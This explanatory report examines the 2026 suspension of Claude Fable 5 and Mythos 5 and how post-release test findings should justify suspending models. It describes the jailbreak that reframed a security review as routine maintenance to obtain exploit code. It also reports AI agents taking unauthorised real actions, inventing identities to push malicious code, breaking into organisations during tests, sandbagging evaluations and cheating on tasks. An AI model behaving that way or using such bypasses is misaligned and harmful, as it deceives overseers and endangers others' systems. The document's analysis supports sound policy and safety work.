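# Suspending a Released AI Model on Test Evidence, Before Any Harm

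## What does it mean to suspend an AI model before it has done harm?

Suspending an AI model means stopping all access to it after its release, with the possibility of restoring access later. A developer can do this voluntarily or under a government order. The hard case is a model that has hurt nobody, so far as anyone knows, but that tests after release show can do something dangerous, tends to do it unasked, or has protections that fail. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer under a US government order that followed such a finding.

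### Where the model runs

For practical purposes, an AI model is its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic, like most frontier developers, keeps the weights of its leading models private and hosts the models itself. People send requests through a chat application, and companies' software sends them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The model runs in a data centre, and only its answer is sent back to the user. Because every request passes through machines that the developer owns or rents, the developer can refuse requests from one user, one country or everybody.

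Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release (monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, discontinue the model) and notes that none of these is possible for a copy that somebody has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and it cannot roll back those copies.

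Some partial remedies remain. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which is a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out. A motivated wrongdoer can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one. The developer cannot repair the copies in circulation, because it cannot make anyone install an update. Users can also turn off a filter that ships with the model, and they can undo protections added in training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse "unlearning", a technique meant to make a model resist harmful modification. Keeping harmful material out of the training data holds up better, about ten times better by the 2026 report's figure,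 though it may reduce useful abilities.

With open weights, the decision has to be made before release, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing, in which evaluators deliberately fine-tune the model for harm, as a necessary step before publication. Suspension works only for hosted models, and only while no one else has the weights. Thieves who copied them would have something very like an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

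### Ways of pulling back

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out options for developers whose models turn out to be dangerous after release. Switching the model off completely is one, but most leave it running. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter outputs that look like malware or viral genomes, or stop the model from browsing the web and calling other programs. This report calls all of these measures *tighter safeguards*.

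*Rollback* means replacing the current version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users keep a working product, but the developer needs an earlier version that lacks the fault. If the developer isn't sure it has one, it may have to pull several versions, O'Brien and colleagues note. *Suspension* temporarily removes all access. *Withdrawal*, or *recall*, takes the model off the market with no assumption that it will return.

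The sources use these terms inconsistently. O'Brien and colleagues have a category called "full market removal", but in their example the fictional company repairs its model and restores service, which makes it a suspension in the sense used here. In a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling" a deployed model while also promising to work on restoring access. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall includes any measure aimed at "disabling the use" of a system already made available to deployers. The definition of a recall doesn't mention permanence, so temporarily switching off a hosted system could well count as one.

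Suspending a released model differs from holding back an unreleased one because it takes something away from people who have built on it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both decisions cost the companies money, but nobody lost a service they already relied on. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues remark that neither had been out long enough for many people to depend on it.

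### What a test can find

Findings about a model come in three sorts, and the case for suspension looks different for each.

A *capability finding* concerns what a model can do when someone pushes it to perform. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) says, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge, while human experts scored 22.0%.

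A *propensity finding* concerns what a model tends to do without anyone asking. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its assigned task, get permission for certain actions, or report its work to the user. A model's skills do not determine its tendencies, nor the reverse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that place models under pressure, found that general capability was largely independent of safe behaviour, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

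A *safeguard finding* shows that someone can get past the protections around a model, usually with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that makes the model do what its developer has trained or filtered it not to do. A narrow jailbreak extracts a particular piece of help in particular circumstances, while a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. By the company's account, the technique behind the government's order amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it.

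A weakness found in a safeguard matters only to the extent that the capability behind it gives users more help than the tools they already have. This extra help is called *counterfactual uplift*. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues, who call nearly the same quantity "marginal risk", give a caution that weakens this defence. If every new model is only slightly riskier than the last, each passes the comparison, and the total risk can still grow a great deal.

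### Why findings come late

O'Brien and colleagues give two reasons why developers make some important discoveries about a model only after release, even when they tested it beforehand. Testing misses things, and a model can become more dangerous after it is released.

Tests before release miss problems partly because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for any team to try them all, while after release a very large public tries them every day. Small changes in wording can also matter. Researchers whose work Bengio and colleagues review got past some models' refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models also increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when under evaluation ("sandbagging"). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, concludes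 that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. So a model can pass its tests before release and fail one afterwards without the developer having been careless.

The format of a test also affects what it can reveal. Many safety tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast this with the position of an agent, a model wrapped in software (a "scaffold") that feeds it information and carries out its commands. A model asked outright whether it would copy itself to escape replacement picks yes or no. An agent in an office would have to piece the same situation together from lunch plans, a chatty email about an upgrade and a list of files, and it would have the means to act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence against generalising from such answers to agents is preliminary.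 *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. A laboratory that tries a new format on an old model may well get a new finding.

What a model can do may also change after release. Users work out better prompts, and programmers connect the model to search engines, code interpreters and other models. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that leaves the model's weights unchanged and only raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. Clumsy agent software that used to stall becomes usable, and somebody uses it to destabilise a small country.

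Outsiders using their own methods also find problems. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon researchers identified the potential jailbreak in Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic had predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would be worse.

### From a test score to a victim

Evidence that a released model is dangerous runs from indirect to conclusive. Roughly, from weakest to strongest:

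1. **A proxy test score.** The model does well on questions that stand in for a dangerous task, such as the virology test above. Nobody has seen it help anyone make anything.
2. **Behaviour in a simulation.** The model acts, with tools, in a staged environment. *PropensityBench* works this way, recording whether models under pressure reach for tools that they ought to leave alone.
3. **A test that spilled into real systems.** The evaluators meant to keep the exercise contained and failed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded real actions that its researchers had not authorised in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity trial, as UA.News reports. One agent invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.
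4. **Observed misuse without loss.** Real users get dangerous help from the released model, and someone notices before damage follows. O'Brien and colleagues' fictional Company C is in this position when its model starts giving out a process for making airborne rabies, and it cuts off all access.
5. **Realized harm.** Modified open-weight image models, Casper and colleagues report, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

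This order ranks the evidence by how certain it makes us about the real world, not by how bad the danger is. A government could reasonably worry more about a middling score on a test involving pandemic pathogens than about a proven case of petty fraud.

*Pre-harm evidence* means findings from tests, analysis or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that someone obtains before any known injury or loss from the product in use. On the scale, its upper limit falls between misuse without loss and realized harm. Official definitions draw a line in about the same place. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses "AI incident" for events that lead to harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Under the EU AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an event is a "serious incident" only if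 it has resulted in death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights. Other bodies define incidents more broadly. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), so the same near miss can be an incident there and a hazard under the OECD's definition.

Tests that spill into the real world are hard to classify. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Those organisations suffered an intrusion like any other, but for somebody deciding about the product that customers use, it is still a test result. This report counts it as pre-harm evidence and uses *realized incident* to mean an event outside testing in which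 the model caused or contributed to actual harm. That is a choice of definition, and the three organisations might reasonably object to it.

It can also be unclear whether there was any loss. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research Australian health spending got into a government statistics portal and three other systems. The portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that store individual claims. People disagree about whether this was harm or only trespass.

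The word "known" matters because calling a finding "pre-harm" describes only what people have noticed so far. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the event almost three months after it happened. Google disclosed in September, and only after a newspaper inquired, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

### Two ways to be wrong

A *trigger* is the stated kind and strength of evidence that permits or requires a suspension. Wherever a developer or government sets the trigger on this scale, it can still make two mistakes. A *false alarm* is a suspension over a danger that turns out to be absent or too small to justify it. A *missed alarm* is a failure to act on a warning that turns out to be correct.

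Suspending a model can injure people, and so can leaving it available. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to break customers' applications and, in certain industries, to cause deaths or significant economic harm. Customers may also leave for a less careful competitor. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A rule that suspends models based on proxy scores would catch dangers early but would also suspend many harmless models. A rule that waits for actual harm would rarely suspend a model without cause, but someone would have to be harmed first.

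A false alarm is harder to recognise than a missed one. A missed alarm usually comes to light because the harm happens and people look for the warning, but a suspended model does no damage whether or not it was dangerous. Finding out whether it was dangerous takes further tests on the suspended model, which have the same limits as the test that led to the suspension.

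## What happened when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were taken offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with two levels of protection, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and Anthropic had repeatedly said that these skills were too dangerous for general release, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Since April it had offered an earlier Mythos model only through Project Glasswing, so that partners could repair their own software before attackers found the flaws. The programme began with 12 American technology and finance companies. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. The public got Fable 5, which had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

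Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection. Anthropic wrote that the US government had also taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

That week, Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios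 reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and failed. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm and told the company it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no details. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. It got its last reply just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and an error message at 9:59.

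### An export licence instead of a recall

Lutnick told Anthropic that until further notice it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not order a recall. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's copy of the letter, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

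The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

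The order was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian in Texas as well as one in Toronto, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company could comply only by shutting everybody out.

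The order did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5, or from using Amazon's bypass on it. That makes export control an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard, since the fault is the same for every user. Export law depends on who receives an item, so Lutnick did not have to identify a defect, show how serious it was or say what repair would satisfy him. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky* points out that he did not mention cybersecurity at all. The public therefore has no official account of the danger from the day of the order.

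Lawyers disagree about whether the route was lawful. The main objection is that using a hosted model is not receiving an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks it now. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that Fable 5's users never see its weights or code.

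Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code, with much effort, from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finding the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills do give a factual basis for worry about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for extending that worry to every foreigner. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order.

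In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their sign-off to send an "is informed" letter, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 statute he cited, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Kessler's explanation may not settle that question, because it does not address the statute.

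### "Fix it or withdraw it"

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He wrote on the Saturday that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) gives the same sequence of events. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

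The government had a serious argument, and much of it came from Anthropic, which had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Fable 5 was Mythos behind a set of filters, so it was reasonable to fear a hole in them. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was trivial. It pointed to what other public models could do, and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that a model used by hundreds of millions of people should not be withdrawn over a narrow bypass. If regulators applied this standard to everyone, the company wrote, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in the industry has narrow holes. This is a strong argument against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a shutdown,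 but a weaker one against the rule that the official described to Axios, which would cover only models at the level of Mythos or above. Anthropic also believes that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and if that is right, the official's rule would still put every public release of such a model at risk of a shutdown.

On either account, Anthropic declined to pull the models while it had a choice, because it thought the finding did not justify doing so. Its two published accounts don't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, so they don't settle whether Amodei refused one. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came with no earlier sign that the government saw a threat, which conflicts with the official's story of hours of talks that morning. Anthropic already knew about the bypass from Amazon, however. The 90-minute deadline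 was too short to retrain a safeguard. Withdrawing the models was more feasible, since Anthropic later switched both off within five hours of getting the letter.

Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop a release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. On 12 June, Anthropic objected that the government had acted without a transparent statutory process that had a technical basis.

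### What the bypass produced

The most detailed outside description of Amazon's work comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked for a security review but cooperated when they framed the job as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several more steps by hand. Moussouris considers this everyday work for people who defend software, and says Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse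 at defence.

People familiar with Amazon's concerns described the problem differently to Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They worried that Fable 5 would write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Security teams write these to understand what they are fixing, but an attacker can start from one too. On 12 June Anthropic had understated the problem, mentioning only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

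The same post contains the main evidence that the finding didn't matter. When Anthropic ran the task on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. If that is right, the bypass didn't help an attacker do anything they couldn't already do with other models, at least on the examples in Amazon's report.

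Anthropic had a large financial stake in this result and ran the tests itself. The post gives no prompts, success rates or number of attempts. But the claim is probably true within its limits. It is detailed and names competitors' models, and Amazon, which had written the report, and the government, which was acting on it, were both well placed to catch a false claim.

Amazon's examples can't show whether the bypass unlocked the rare skills of a Mythos model, because Haiku can handle them too. The results would have looked the same even if the technique could also have gotten Fable 5 to break well-defended software that no other model could break. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, which fits the report, but ruling out the worse case would require trying the technique on hard targets. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anyone doing so.

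Anthropic gives a reason to expect that such a test would fail. It sets its classifiers to block more than they need to, including many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. A request can get through the outer part of the margin and still be far from dangerous, and Anthropic thinks this is what happened. Much of the dispute is therefore about how wide Anthropic set the margin. Amazon's researchers did get Fable 5 to do something that the safeguards were supposed to block, but it may well not have needed blocking.

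There has been little independent checking of these claims. Moussouris has relevant credentials, including a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic is not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she reviewed the experiment without repeating it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Moussouris, who signed a letter to Lutnick with colleagues, says those colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. Their support is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but it doesn't help establish whether the finding was correct.

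The check that should carry the most weight comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's technical experts thought highly of protections that the government had found inadequate. But this account comes from Anthropic's post announcing that its product was back, and Spencer Fane's repetition of it relies on the same post. Safeguards can also be very strong overall and still have a specific weakness. Kessler mentioned CAISI too, when members of the House committee pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis before the order, but he did not say what CAISI had found or when.

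### China and other possible motives

Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor that the White House had imposed the export limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If a hostile group was already exploiting the bypass, officials were responding to misuse in progress, and the episode is a much less useful example of suspending a model on test results. But Albergotti relied on one unnamed source and could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. He also did not report that the group had used Amazon's bypass, or Fable 5 at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

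Later coverage, such as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, links China to the bypass but warns that this motive rests on anonymous sources. No public evidence supports it. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, only the researchers who found the bypass had it, and there is no known misuse.

The suspicion may have originated with SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which was among about 150 organisations Anthropic added to Project Glasswing in early June. The White House had SK Telecom's access revoked over alleged ties to China days before the export order, according to the Wired reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denies having such ties. A person close to Anthropic told Wired, in *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*,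 that the company saw SK Telecom's access and Amazon's finding as separate issues. Albergotti doesn't name SK Telecom, so identifying it as his "China-linked group" is a guess. If the guess is right, Anthropic had given the group access as a customer and had already revoked it.

The Korean affair still matters because it suggests that officials had other reasons to act. The Washington Post reported, in Herrera and Nolan's summary, that Anthropic's growing list of partners had damaged national security officials' trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This would explain the legal route, since a regulation about foreign military intelligence makes much more sense as a response to fears about who was getting access to Mythos than as a response to a faulty filter.

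Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the later order. Kessler denied that the order was based on a telephone call and said officials had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. Most likely, Amazon's finding triggered a decision that parts of the government already wanted, in which case the finding did not have to justify the shutdown by itself.

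### What changed before the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say no one knows how to build them.

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Returning the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense as export control, since Commerce could vet the organisations on a list but not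 the public, though it looks backwards as a response to a jailbreak.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which partly supports Moussouris's view.

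Lutnick attached three commitments to the release: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's own list also included computing power for joint research and earlier access for designated agencies to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before release. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Few of these promises concern the flaw that Amazon found. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and provided no notice,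 hearing or appeal.

### Was it a false alarm?

On the bypass alone, the public evidence leans towards Fable 5 having been safe when it was taken offline on 12 June. Weaker models could apparently do the same things, the one outside expert known to have read the paper thought the work was harmless, and nobody has identified a victim or anyone who misused the model. Fable 5 came back with a different classifier, so its record since July cannot show whether the earlier version was safe.

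Three pieces of evidence would better show whether the order was justified. The first is a rerun of Amazon's technique against the original safeguards, done by someone other than Anthropic, on targets that only a Mythos-class model can break. If the classifiers stopped it, the danger was too small to justify the order. If they did not, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was irrelevant and the government was right, perhaps by luck.

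The second is a search of Fable 5's logs. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days on this model specifically to investigate jailbreaks. Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days when it was taken offline, so the company then had logs covering all of its public use. Its 30 June post does not mention looking for other people who had used the same trick. Finding none would also have been strong evidence against the China story.

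The third is whatever assessment the government had on 12 June. The four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind his decision. They also asked whether models still on sale had the same ability, whether Commerce had judged all models by one standard, when officials first raised the matter with the developer, and whether the developer had a chance to fix the problem. They requested answers by 26 June, in a classified session if necessary. The dates of the evaluations matter as much as their contents, because an evaluation finished after the shutdown could show that the order was correct without showing that anyone had grounds to know it at the time.

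## What can a test finding after release show?

Rerunning Amazon's experiment would settle what a user could get Fable 5 to do, but not whether anyone would then have been hurt. Several other things have to go wrong before anyone is hurt, and they depend on whether the test finding concerns a model's abilities, its tendencies or its safeguards.

### From a high score to a finished experiment

gpt-oss-120b beat human experts on written virology questions. Before that ability hurts anyone, a person who wants to do harm has to ask for help, get past the model's safeguards, tell good advice from bad, obtain equipment and materials, and carry out weeks of delicate work by hand. The score measures only the quality of the advice, and usually only when an expert has written the question.

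Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people on the later steps. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups received safety training, but no biology instruction or guidance on which materials to use. Their five tasks together stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

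Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core of the sequence (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had picked the models for their high scores on biology tests, but the beginners who used them did not finish more often. The models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners lack the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

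This doesn't show that the AI was useless, because only nine people finished and so few successes leave a wide margin of error. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to under 2%, or raising it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates (18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it). At the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

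Their other measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3% succeeded. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

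The trial was easier than a real attack because participants had the materials at hand, did the tasks separately and met no safeguards. A real attacker would have to get the materials, combine the tasks and get past any safeguards. But the participants were beginners with four hours' training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025, so the result may understate what a skilled person could do with a current model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They add that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, where the trial's models performed poorly. A virology score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model would help a beginner make a virus, but the trial doesn't show that a late-2026 model would be safe in the hands of a trained biologist.

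### Why a score is a minimum

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked time, tools or a good prompt, so a test result sets a lower limit on ability. Evaluators usually cap how much computing an agent may use, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

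In December 2026 AISI published test results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6 Astra took control of it in all 11 runs that finished. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI believes both Astra models can probably do more than this.

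There is still a considerable gap between that result and a break-in at a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network had automated defences but no security staff responding to alarms. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI's researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, said a real-world attacker would have to get a first foothold, deal with the developer's monitoring, and avoid or outpace the defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but said nobody should take it as proof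 that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, so the models could reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. A test result sets a lower limit on a model's ability only for the task the model actually performed, which may be easier than the one the evaluators intended.

Evaluators also overstate a model's skill at the intended task if they count runs in which it cheated as successes. Finding a way around the rules is itself a skill, though, and arguably a more worrying one. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). The lowest rate among the five models tested was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview.

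### Would the model do it unasked?

A dangerous tendency can cause harm without a malicious user. For that to happen, the model has to encounter a situation in ordinary use like the one in the test, behave the same way, get past the safeguards around it, and succeed against a real target.

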